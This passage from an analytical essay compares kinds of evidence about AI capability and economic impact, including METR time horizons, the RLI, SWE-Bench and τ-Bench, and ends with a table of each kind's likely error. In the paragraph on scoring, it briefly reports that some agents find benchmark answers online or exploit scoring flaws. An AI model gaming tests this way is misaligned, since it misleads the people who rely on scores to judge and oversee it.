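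This weakens a common kind of forecast, which takes the current time horizon, assumes a doubling time and picks a task length that would amount to doing a real job. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, a model's horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about thirteen and a half months. That forecast may be right for well-specified software tasks, but for other work it can be too early or too late. A model with a month-long horizon in software might still be unable to playtest a game for ten minutes. But waiting for a month-long horizon before expecting AI to do 100-hour projects may be too late, since long projects on the RLI succeeded at least as often as short ones.

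The AI Futures Project can partly justify relying on METR's time horizons, because the AI research that drives its scenario consists largely of programming, and METR measures horizons on roughly that kind of work. The same reasoning doesn't support forecasts of when AI will do other jobs. Those forecasts need a separate estimate for each kind of work, or a measure such as the automation rate that doesn't depend on assumptions about task length.

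### Why benchmarks ran ahead of the economy

For years AI models reached expert scores on examinations while having little visible effect on the economy. In *The Real Reason AI Benchmarks Haven't Reflected Economic Impacts* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch argue that people built benchmarks mostly to compare models. They needed tasks that a computer could mark easily and that were just within reach of the models of the time, so that scores would separate the better models from the worse. A realistic week of office work would not have done this, because every model would have scored zero. The benchmarks therefore left out most of what makes work hard, and high scores on them did not imply that AI could do a job.

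If their explanation is right, realistic tests should give much lower scores. The RLI confirmed this six months later, when the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The gap should also narrow as test makers choose more realistic tasks, and Epoch has since built such tests from its own staff's work.

Scoring also explains part of the gap. According to Kirgis and colleagues, software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a well-known programming benchmark, because they want more from a change than passing tests. Some agents also find the answers online or exploit flaws in the scoring. Benchmark scores therefore overstate how well AI systems perform at work.

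Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of agents handling airline customers in a simulation called τ-Bench and found that faulty or ambiguous tasks had cut a measure of consistent success nearly in half. Other studies they collect attribute half or more of the failed tasks to errors with tools. A firm that gave the same model working tools might get more from it than the score suggests. So Ho and Denain are probably right about the benchmarks of the early 2020s, but in late 2026 any score, high or low, needs checking against the logs before people draw conclusions about work from it.

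Even a perfectly realistic benchmark would leave some gap between test scores and economic impact, because economic impact depends on what firms have done with AI as well as on what it can do. Firms would still face the delays that Amodei and others describe after a model passed the benchmark.

### The kinds of evidence compared

The last column of this table gives the most likely error when someone uses the evidence to judge how capable the AI is on its own.

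| Evidence | Who picks the tasks | Human help allowed | Novelty of the tasks | What it shows of breadth | What it shows of transfer | Likeliest error and its direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customers | Unlimited and unrecorded | Mostly routine work | Little, since many customers may buy the same use | Almost nothing | Too low when prices fall or adoption lags |
| Usage logs | Users | Users split up jobs and correct answers | Mixed | What people think worth trying | Little | Too high, because requests count even when the answers are bad |
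| Employment records | Employers | Staff remain in charge | Routine work | Very little | Almost nothing | Too low, because small savings of time do not change payrolls |
| Surveys | Managers and developers | Usually a good deal | Mostly routine work | A rough list of fields where AI is in use | Little without a record of preparation | Too high, because people overestimate their gains |
| Case reports | The firm or its supplier | Often heavy | From routine to unprecedented | Proof that one thing is possible | Some, if the preparation is on record | Too high, because failures go unreported |
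| Field experiments | Researchers and a host firm | A worker is responsible throughout | Usually routine work | One job at a time | Little | Either way, because a worker's gain differs from the AI's own ability |
| Tests from paid work | Test makers, using professionals' assignments | None during the task, but people prepare the brief | New examples of known work | Good within the fields covered | Some, if the developer has not trained for them | Too high for whole jobs, because the brief is complete |
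| Open-world evaluations | Researchers | A little, recorded in the logs | Often high | One long job at a time | Good for that job | Either way, because there are so few attempts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | None | New games in a known format | Little outside games | The most direct evidence, but only between similar games | Too high for other work, if models practised on similar games |
| Cognitive battery | Researchers, from a theory of human ability | None | Mostly familiar kinds of test | Good when read ability by ability | Some, from on-the-spot reasoning | Too high, because the total hides a missing ability |
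| Epoch Capabilities Index | The makers of existing benchmarks | None | Mixed | An average level without the gaps | Almost nothing | Too high where the benchmarks leave out hard parts of work |
| Time horizon | METR | None | New tasks, mostly in software | Little outside software | Little | Too high for other fields, too low for models above the ceiling |
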